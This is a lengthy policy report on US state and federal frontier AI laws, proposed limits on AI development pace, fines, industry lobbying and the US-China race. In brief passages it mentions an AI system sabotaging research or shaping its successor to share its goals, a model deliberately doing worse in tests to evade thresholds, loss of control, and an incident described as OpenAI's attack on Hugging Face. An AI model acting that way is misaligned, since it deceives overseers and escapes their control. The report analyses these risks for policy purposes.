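SB 53 requires a company to keep its current promises but doesn't stop it from promising less. The company must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve either. On February 24, 2026, almost eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train models without adequate safeguards.

### How large are the fines?

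The RAISE Act's main duties begin at $500 million of annual revenue. For a company at that threshold, a first fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue. The EU AI Act caps fines at 3 percent of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company, 3 percent would be $15 million, so the slightly higher €15 million cap would apply.

The gap grows as the company's revenue grows. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion from July to September 2026, which is about $1 million every eight minutes, or $67.2 billion a year at that rate.

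| Annual revenue | New York, first violation | New York, later violation | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 0.6% | €15 million, or slightly over 3% |
| $67.2 billion | 0.0015% | 0.0045% | About $2 billion, or 3% |

These are maximums, and regulators usually ask for less. But the state limits apply to each violation, so a company that breaks several duties could owe several fines. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and might force the company to hand over internal documents, which could worry executives much more than the fine.

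The fines are still far too small to make a company slow down when that would be expensive. Under the optimistic growth figures used earlier, a three-month delay could cost Anthropic as much as $57 billion in revenue over a year. Even Europe's maximum fine is a small fraction of that. The state penalties may be enough to make a company publish a report, which costs little to write.

### Enforcement so far

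No company is publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026 and has not announced any such fines.

New York is building the largest enforcement operation of the three states. Its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust hired its first full-time employee in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Large developers must fund the office, which can also write new reporting rules. It opened AI safety registration on November 10. *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul also announced a $55 million AI research centre. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James created a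 unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

James had already asked AI workers in September to report unsafe or illegal practices through a confidential portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). These reports could matter a great deal because the state has no inspectors inside the companies. But the RAISE Act, unlike the California and Illinois laws, contains no whistleblower protections of its own.

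### Washington's position

Congress has passed no general law on private AI systems. A report on the New York law, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026), found none among the current Congress's statutes as of November 4. The White House prefers that companies police themselves, as they promised in the September Accord.

The administration has also tried to stop states from filling the gap. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Supporters of preemption then tried and failed to attach a similar measure to that year's defence bill.

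On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025)). An executive order can't repeal state laws, which only Congress or a court can override, so companies still have to comply with them.

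Supporters of preemption reasonably complain that developers sell the same model everywhere, so each new state law could add another deadline, form and fee. The three frontier laws reduce this problem by using almost the same definitions, and all three allow a state to accept reports made under an equivalent federal standard. Overriding these laws before any such standard exists would leave developers with no general duty under American law to publish or follow a safety framework.

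The federal government reviews some models before release, but no statute requires developers to submit them. Crowell & Moring describes the review system, which Trump created by executive order in 2026, as voluntary and says the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers. Officials have reportedly used it, or private pressure, to hold back several models. A company that refused would risk losing government business and goodwill, so "voluntary" may understate the pressure on it. Without a statute, a company that thinks officials have treated it unfairly also has no clear way to appeal.

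### The Public Citizen lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models. No existing AI law allows an official to do that. Claims Journal reported that the case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

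California's unfair competition law suits this strategy in some ways. It covers unfair conduct that no specific statute forbids, and its main remedy is a court order to stop. The companies also can't easily dismiss the danger as fantasy, because their own executives have described it. SB 53 states that it doesn't relieve companies of their duties under other laws, which weakens any argument that complying with SB 53 is enough.

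The suit faces serious obstacles, however. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting resources to fight the practice, but the nonprofits would still have to prove that they did. California courts also sometimes refuse to settle complicated questions of economic policy that they think belong to lawmakers. A judge would have to define "most advanced", decide how much risk is unfair, and supervise the largest companies in the industry. The suit seems unlikely to stop AI development, though it could force the companies to disclose more of what they know.

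### What the companies did while lawmakers wrote the rules

California's legislature first passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to be able to shut a model down completely. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it.

Anthropic asked lawmakers to weaken SB 1047, in particular by removing the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After lawmakers made some of the changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A California State Assembly committee analysis calls the bill's successor, SB 53, "much narrower" and "very light-touch".

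New York's law was weakened in a similar way. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 also banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after lobbying by the technology industry. The final version drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines by 90 percent. Hochul said the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That is a fair criticism of a phrase like "unreasonable risk", but lawmakers could have defined the phrase instead of deleting the ban.

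The companies have been friendlier to the weaker laws:

| Rule | Companies' positions |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |
| RAISE Act | Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support when Hochul signed it |
| SB 315 | Anthropic and OpenAI supported it |
| EU code of practice | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed; xAI signed only the safety chapter; Meta refused |

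A law can pass with little resistance once the leading companies accept it, as SB 315 did in Illinois. The Daily Herald reports that the bill passed the House unanimously and that only five senators voted against it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei takes credit for helping to pass all three state laws. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed them, and that companies should first have to disclose what they were doing. He now considers disclosure insufficient and wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases.

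Amodei's explanation for the change is plausible, because Mythos and the Hugging Face attack made the risks much more concrete. But in 2024 Anthropic asked California to remove from SB 1047 the power to act before harm happens, which is close to the power Amodei now requests. If the bill had become law in its original form, California might already have that power.

The industry's political spending reflects less well on it. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future favours a single national framework over state rules, and it chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress, as its first target.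 Meta set up its own super PACs to influence state elections.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This spending matches its public position better than its main rivals' spending matches theirs, although a company can also benefit from rules that it already follows and its competitors don't.

Brockman donated personally, so his money doesn't prove that OpenAI's support for regulation is insincere. But he also signed the White House Accord for the company, and voters in Bores's district would have had trouble distinguishing OpenAI's position from its president's. Preferring national rules is also not the same as opposing all rules. The test of the donors' support for regulation is whether they will back candidates who would vote for a strict federal law, not just one that overrides state laws.

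The leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, but in October, according to 張, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google told a New York City Council hearing that they could not commit to automatically withholding a model that failed an independent safety test. They may have worried about badly designed tests, but they could have said which tests they would accept.

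## What laws to limit the pace are proposed, and what is said against them?

No law in force limits how fast a company may develop AI, but several proposals would. One would make companies wait before using a new model to help build the next. Others would limit how capable models may be, ration computing power or ban superintelligence. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI published two of these proposals on November 30, 2026.

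### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's outline for a federal law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describe its five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or puts one to work internally, and discloses serious incidents.
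2. **Testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government can block a release, internal use or a training run.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outsiders roughly employee-like access, on the model of bank supervision.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company waits before it uses a much stronger model to improve future ones.
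5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The power to block a model would be the biggest change, because no American agency has it by statute. Amodei wants a defined procedure for using it, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Officials have reportedly already held back several models in private, so a statute might make the government's decisions fairer as well as stronger.

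In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill from Anthropic. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk, and neither test clearly covers a model whose main danger is that it speeds up AI research. Amodei's November wording, "an unacceptable risk to the public", is broader but vaguer.

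For the fifth principle, Amodei suggests that the government either limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research or block new models that lack matching safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei prefers blocking models because it rewards companies for making safer technology. A new law could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when to block a model.

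Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay, which makes it a better example of precaution than OpenAI's pauses. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days is longer, but it would usually delay the next model by much less than that.

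### One model under the waiting rule

Suppose a company already has Model A and finishes training a much stronger Model B on March 1. Under a 90-day rule, the following would happen:

1. Testers compare the two models. If B has "significantly greater capabilities", nobody may use it to make future frontier models more capable until May 30.
2. The company can still sell B if it passes the safety tests, and customers can use it for medicine or engineering. Staff can probably use it for safety research too, since Anthropic's own 14-day wait allows this.
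3. Researchers start building Model C with A's help.
4. On May 30 they switch to B, unless the agency has extended the wait.

Suppose building C would take six months with A's help or four months with B's. Without the rule, C is ready on July 1. With the rule, the researchers do half the work with A in the first three months and the other half with B in the next two. C is ready on August 1, so the 90-day wait delays it by only one month.

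In general, if B makes research *s* times as fast as A does, and building C takes longer than the wait, then

*delay = length of the wait × (1 − 1/s)*

| How much B speeds up research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

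The rule would have little effect on companies while each model helps with research only slightly more than the last, but it would slow them more as AI takes over that work. If AI could design and train its successor almost instantly, a 90-day wait would still allow only about four generations a year, compared with 26 under Anthropic's 14-day version. However, the rule would not limit how much more capable each generation could be.

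A company could evade the rule by dividing B into several upgrades, none of them "significantly greater" than the last. It could also use an unfinished version of B before training officially ended, or describe research on training efficiency as safety work. Evaluators who can read the company's records would have a good chance of catching the last two evasions. A rival could also buy access to B and use it for its own research, so the law would have to require sellers to watch for this.

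### OpenAI's common limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also propose to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future.

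They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its score is

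*log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(p)*

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. A model that gave the correct token a probability of one half every time would score ln 2, or about 0.69.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

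Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log-probability of −900, the one that splits it into 1,200 tokens scores 0.75 per token and the one that splits it into 1,500 scores 0.60. Only the second falls below a limit of 0.7. Regulators could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead and testing every model on the same private text.

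Reinforcement learning is a harder problem. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score essentially measures pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. A company could stop just short of the limit and then use reinforcement learning to make the model far more capable. Perplexity still has an advantage over computing power, because it also reflects more efficient training methods. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks it is better than computing power alone, though perhaps not exactly the right measure.

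The comparison with people could also weaken the limit. If "people" includes people using AI, each better model makes them more capable and so justifies a higher limit for the next one. OpenAI's definition of superintelligence compares AI with people assisted by AI.

Constantin notes that the plan has no numerical first limit, no inspector and no penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes what currently binds OpenAI, but Pachocki's milestone gives lawmakers a starting point. In October, after Altman described three pacing proposals to employees, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon learn how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

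### The AI Futures Project's options

The most detailed domestic designs come from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, think the US government could make companies slow down now, with little preparation, and then move to better rules. They offer four options and would have the government choose only one of the middle two:

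- **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving frontier models, including internal ones. One way to enforce this is to make them spend all their computing power on running models for outside customers.
- **Shares of computing power.** Companies spend at least, say, 70 percent of their computing power on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish.
- **Older models only.** Companies can use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months ago, perhaps nine.
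- **A maximum level of risk.** Independent assessors estimate how dangerous each company's work is, and the government sets a limit.

The second option would leave at most 5 percent of a company's computing power for private research and everything else. In Gan's model of the race, labs start by using 50 percent for research, so the rule would cut that by at least 90 percent. Auditors wouldn't have to decide whether the published work was about safety, because a company that used its safety share to make AI more capable would have to publish nearly all the code and output, where competitors could use it. The company's best way around the rule might be to sell computing power to a friendly customer that secretly did research for it.

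The nine-month rule is a stricter version of Amodei's wait. In the earlier example, the company would have to build all of Model C with Model A, and C would arrive two months late instead of one. Lifland and colleagues add that the rule would delay when an AI system could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. A company might try to evade the rule by training an old model on a new one's answers.

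Lifland and colleagues think a limit on risk is the best option if the government can implement it well, because companies could speed up whenever they found a safer method. Their example is a limit of 1 percent existential risk a month, which would let a company create about an 11 percent risk over a year (1 − 0.99¹²). A much lower limit would be easier to defend, but nobody can yet measure the risk precisely enough to enforce one.

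### Who would regulate?

By July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each proposed a different kind of regulator, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported.

Amodei wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block models from its first day. The agency could fail if it relied too much on developers' staff, as the FAA did on Boeing's when it certified the 737 MAX.

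Hassabis prefers something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. FINRA's members pay for it, and it can fine them or expel them from the business. The AI body he proposes would begin with voluntary reviews before release, which could later become a condition for selling a model. It could probably hire experts faster than a government agency, but until the reviews became compulsory, a company could ignore it when caution would hurt its business most.

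Altman proposes a US-led forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and reports violations but can't close a plant itself. The forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and would use access to frontier models and markets to encourage compliance. This would put much more pressure on a company that wants to sell its models than on one that keeps its best model for internal research. OpenAI had already supported public control of powerful AI in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), but said it didn't yet know how to design a way for the public to decide the limits.

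Amodei's November principles would do more to slow the race than his rivals' July proposals, because they cover training and internal use as well as release. His proposed regulator would also be the easiest of the three to adapt to enforce a waiting period.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects Trump to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so a strict law would need many Republican votes.

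### Prohibition

Some people want to ban superintelligence instead of slowing its arrival. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Sanders and Casar proposed a ban in Congress in September 2026.

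A ban avoids arguments about whether 60 days is long enough, and it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. But enforcing it would require a test that identifies superintelligence before anyone has built it. A regulator would probably have to use a substitute, such as computing power, scores on capability tests, or how much AI runs its own development. A limit set too low would ban useful and fairly safe systems, while one set too high would take effect too late.

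Lawmakers would also need to cover groups of AI systems, not just individual ones, or a company could argue that no single copy of its "powerful AI" was a superintelligence. They would need a stronger deterrent than the state laws' small fines. One example is an order to stop training, backed by criminal penalties for executives who ignored it.

The table compares the designs. Where a proposal leaves a question open, Congress would have to settle it.

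| Design | What it measures | Who decides | Cost of a breach | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's wait | Days before a new model helps with capability research | A federal agency | Possibly a block on the model | Several small upgrades |
| Amodei's safeguard thresholds | Capabilities compared with safeguards | Perhaps the federal standards centre | A block on training or use | Making a model do worse in tests |
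| OpenAI's common limits | Perplexity and other measures | Open | Open | More reinforcement learning |
| Shares of computing power | Computing power spent on each activity | Independent auditors | For Congress to set | Research by a friendly customer |
| Older models only | Age of the models used for research | Auditors | For Congress to set | Training an old model on a new one's answers |
| Maximum risk | Estimated risk per month | Independent assessors | For Congress to set | Choosing lenient assessors |
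| Prohibition | Whether a system would be superintelligent | Scientists and the public, through some legal body | For Congress to set | Stopping just below the definition |

### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture". *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that big labs can absorb the plan's fixed costs, especially when they sell only one family of models. He doesn't think the rules would work for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

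The point about fixed costs is sound. Anthropic expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years on its evaluation work with Accenture, or about $200 million a year. That is 0.3 percent of its annual revenue at the July to September 2026 rate, but it would be 40 percent for a company that earned $500 million a year. A smaller company would need fewer evaluators, but they would probably still take up a larger share of its revenue.

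Sacks's point about small models is weaker, because Amodei's outline covers only companies at or near the frontier. A business that adapts an existing model for customer service would not have to let evaluators in. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if lawmakers extended the rules to those models.

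The waiting period would also be an odd way for a company to protect its lead, because it slows the leading company most. A start-up that is still catching up has no frontier model to keep out of its research, so it can continue while the leader waits. A cap on every company's computing power might protect incumbents more, because it would spare them an expensive race against one another.

Amodei's position on other laws also counts against the accusation of regulatory capture. Mowshowitz quotes him saying that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to be stricter, and that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Companies trying to capture a regulator usually want the opposite. Anthropic was more open to overriding state safety laws in June, when it accepted that Congress could do so if the federal law was at least as strong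 as Anthropic's own proposal.

The best evidence for or against regulatory capture will be in the bill's final text, because a company that drafts the bill can influence definitions and exemptions that few voters will read. Congress could reduce that influence by having the agency set the details in public, with smaller developers represented, and by making the largest companies pay for evaluations across the industry.

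### Power, overhang and lost cures

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, thinks society needs the ability to restrain AI development, but takes the dangers of restraint seriously, including concentration of power. A government that decides who may train the strongest models could favour its allies or keep those models for itself. Altman and Brockman write that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but a strict licensing system would leave fewer competitors. Limits that also bind government projects, with published decisions and a right of appeal, would reduce this danger but not remove it.

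Carlsmith also worries about a later jump in capability, which AI researchers call an overhang. Suppose a ban on large training runs lasts two years while the supply of computing power doubles each year. The first run after the ban could use four times as much computing power as the last one before it, so the advance might be larger and more sudden than if development had continued. A limit that rises gradually would avoid the worst of this. A waiting period creates less of an overhang because training continues, although researchers could still save up ideas to try when the wait ends.

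Amodei himself has also described the harm that delay can do to people. In his September essay, he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent one in ten of those deaths, a three-month delay in that benefit would mean about 1.5 million more deaths.

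That is a terrible loss, but it is only about 0.02 percent of the world's population. A three-month delay would save more lives on average if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.02 percentage points. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts that chance above 10 percent within a decade, so by his estimate even a small improvement in safety would justify the wait. Someone who thinks the danger is close to zero would reasonably disagree. The choice of rule also matters, because medical researchers could use a new model straight away under Amodei's wait but might never get it under a ban.

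### Could the government do it?

A regulator would need staff who understand frontier training as well as the companies do, but the companies can pay such people far more than a regulator can. Lifland and colleagues admit that their preferred limit on risk is subjective, so it would work badly under a malicious or incompetent government. Even speed is hard to judge, and METR's estimates for Anthropic covered a wide range.

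This is a strong argument against starting with rules that depend on fine judgements about speed or risk, but a much weaker one against rules based on things officials can count, such as days or computing power. Partly for this reason, Lifland and colleagues recommend starting with the simple options while the government develops its own ability to test models. However, their simplest option is a pause, which is the easiest rule to enforce but also one of the most expensive.

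### Is the danger real?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, doubts that the industry is close to an intelligence explosion. He expects companies to give AI any task they can specify clearly, but thinks people will remain essential for the work between tasks. He points to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies but the improvement for users is still unclear. He also notes that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. Naam (2026) is similarly sceptical about recursive self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

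METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup is some evidence on the other side. Constantin also reports that Anthropic said this autumn it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Neither shows that progress will keep accelerating without people.

Yet Narayanan considers full self-improvement a better target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence, because it would remove the people who keep AI under control. A waiting period makes sense whether or not he is right that people will remain the bottleneck. If he is, each new model will speed up research only slightly and the rule will delay companies by a few days, but if he is wrong, it will delay them by weeks or months when they most need the time.

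### Are the plans too weak?

Some critics think this caution about the drawbacks of slowing down is misplaced. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is proposing to slow to 85 when the driver should stop.

Häggström supposes that AI will pass through six more generations before people lose control of it. Anthropic's 14-day wait would then gain 84 days in total, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would gain 360 to 540 days, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain for alignment research. But Häggström assumes that all progress stops during each wait. Researchers would continue with older models, so the real gain would be smaller. If each new model only doubled their speed, the gain would be half as large.

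Amodei still rejects a halt. But VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI already think their companies' strongest internal models are too dangerous to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. If these employees are right, a waiting period that starts only after training would come too late to prevent an accident like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. A regulator with the power to block training runs could prevent such an accident, but only if it acted early and kept the run stopped until the developer had fixed the problem.

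## Would limits in one country let another overtake it?

Limits in one country could let another overtake it if they lasted long enough and applied nowhere else. In September 2026 President Trump rejected the calls to slow down for this reason. TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*, an article with the same name as the employees' petition, quotes him as saying that the US was "leading China on AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. The objection has five steps:

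1. American developers are some months ahead of Chinese ones.
2. A US law slows American developers but not Chinese ones.
3. Chinese developers keep improving their models at the same pace.
4. If the law costs American developers more months of progress than their lead, Chinese developers end up with the most capable AI.
5. China can then use that advantage against the United States.

Step 4 follows from the first three by simple arithmetic, so the argument depends mostly on how large the lead is and what China would do.

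### How large is the American lead?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. By that measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put the gap at about eight months this spring. It had just tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. Its method resembles the grading of a school exam:

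1. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance that a model solves a task is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.
2. It finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.
3. It draws one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones, then measures how many months apart they are.

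On the resulting scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's own results put its model level with American models released two months earlier. The choice of tests explains much of the difference between those results and CAISI's estimate. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on problems from a mathematics contest, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent. CAISI's estimate is more convincing because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and made it harder for developers to train models on the answers by keeping some tests private.

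scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the way researchers match models can also change the estimated gap by months. Suppose a Chinese model released in September scores 100, and American models scored 95 in January and 105 in May. The gap is eight months if researchers match the Chinese model with the January model, and four if they match it with the May model. A trend line, which scaling01 prefers, gives about six.

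Estimates in percentages make the race sound much closer. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found a gap of 2.7 percent in March.

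These percentages can't be converted into months. Stanford's figure compares scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, where people choose between answers from two unnamed models, according to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026). A 39-point lead means people prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. The scale has no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to both scores would cut the gap to 1.6 percent without changing either model.

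The American lead over China may now be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the gap at up to nine months and names export controls and a crackdown on copying American models among the causes. But all these estimates compare released models. American companies use stronger models internally, and outsiders know even less about Chinese developers' unreleased models.

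### How long a slowdown would nine months allow?

Suppose the US has a nine-month lead and slows down on January 1, 2027. The table shows how many months of its lead would remain if both countries would otherwise advance at the same pace.

| | US stops, China's pace unchanged | US stops, China a third slower | US at half pace, China's pace unchanged | US at half pace, China a third slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
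| January 2027 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| July 2027 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| January 2028 | 3 behind | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| July 2028 | 9 behind | 3 behind | 0 | 6 |
| China catches up | October 2027 | Mid-February 2028 | July 2028 | July 2031 |
| Extra time gained by then | 9 months | 13.5 months | 9 months | 27 months |

If China's pace is unchanged, a nine-month lead gives the US at most nine more months for safety research, whether it stops completely or slows gradually. That is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. If the lead is only four months, the US would gain four months.

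If China also slows, the US gains much more. With the normal pace counted as 1, and as long as China is moving faster than the US, the formula is

*extra time = lead × (1 − US pace) ÷ (China's pace − US pace)*

If the two countries moved at the same reduced pace, the lead would never shrink.

The risk of being overtaken is a strong objection to a long slowdown with a fixed end date, but a much weaker one to a short slowdown. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the 90-day wait that Amodei suggests would use up the nine-month lead only after six generations of models. Congress could also let the limits lapse once Chinese developers came close to catching up.

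The table assumes a steady pace of progress, a simplification that favours a slowdown. While American companies were holding back, Chinese developers might reach the point at which AI does most of the research. China's progress would then speed up, and the US might be unable to regain its lead by returning to its old pace.

### Would Chinese developers slow down too?

Chinese developers get some of their progress from American models. In distillation, a developer trains its model on answers from a stronger one, which is much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers itself. A White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The administration has an interest in making that accusation, and nobody has published a reliable estimate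 of how much Chinese progress depends on copying.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is much better for catching up than for overtaking, because the model mostly learns what the stronger one can already do. If American companies stopped releasing better models, Chinese developers would soon have less to copy. A limit on American training would take longer to have this effect, because Chinese developers could keep learning from models already on sale.

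Published research helps Chinese developers too, but probably less than it once did, because leading American companies now keep most of their training methods secret. Chinese developers also have their own methods. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. A developer that good at using limited computing power would still make progress without American help, so the one-third reduction in the table is plausible but only a guess.

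The Chinese government may also have different priorities. Chan, who testified to a congressional committee in April, said that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, healthcare and government, not to achieve AGI. If so, they have less reason to use an American slowdown to try to build superintelligence first. But Alibaba already calls superintelligence its ultimate goal, and the government could change its aims if it saw a chance to take the lead.

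### Chips and stolen models

Export controls could lengthen the American lead by limiting the computing power available to Chinese developers. A company with fewer advanced chips can't run as many experiments or train models as large. It also can't run as many copies of an AI system that does research, which will matter more as AI takes over research.

The most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy is the H200, which is in the company's second tier and requires a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies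 can rent computing power. This closes a gap, because a company can train a model on a chip without importing it.

Export controls on chips work slowly because the chips already in China keep running. The controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, which would eventually leave the US with less influence over Chinese developers. For a slowdown of a year or two, the delay to Chinese training probably matters more than that loss of influence.

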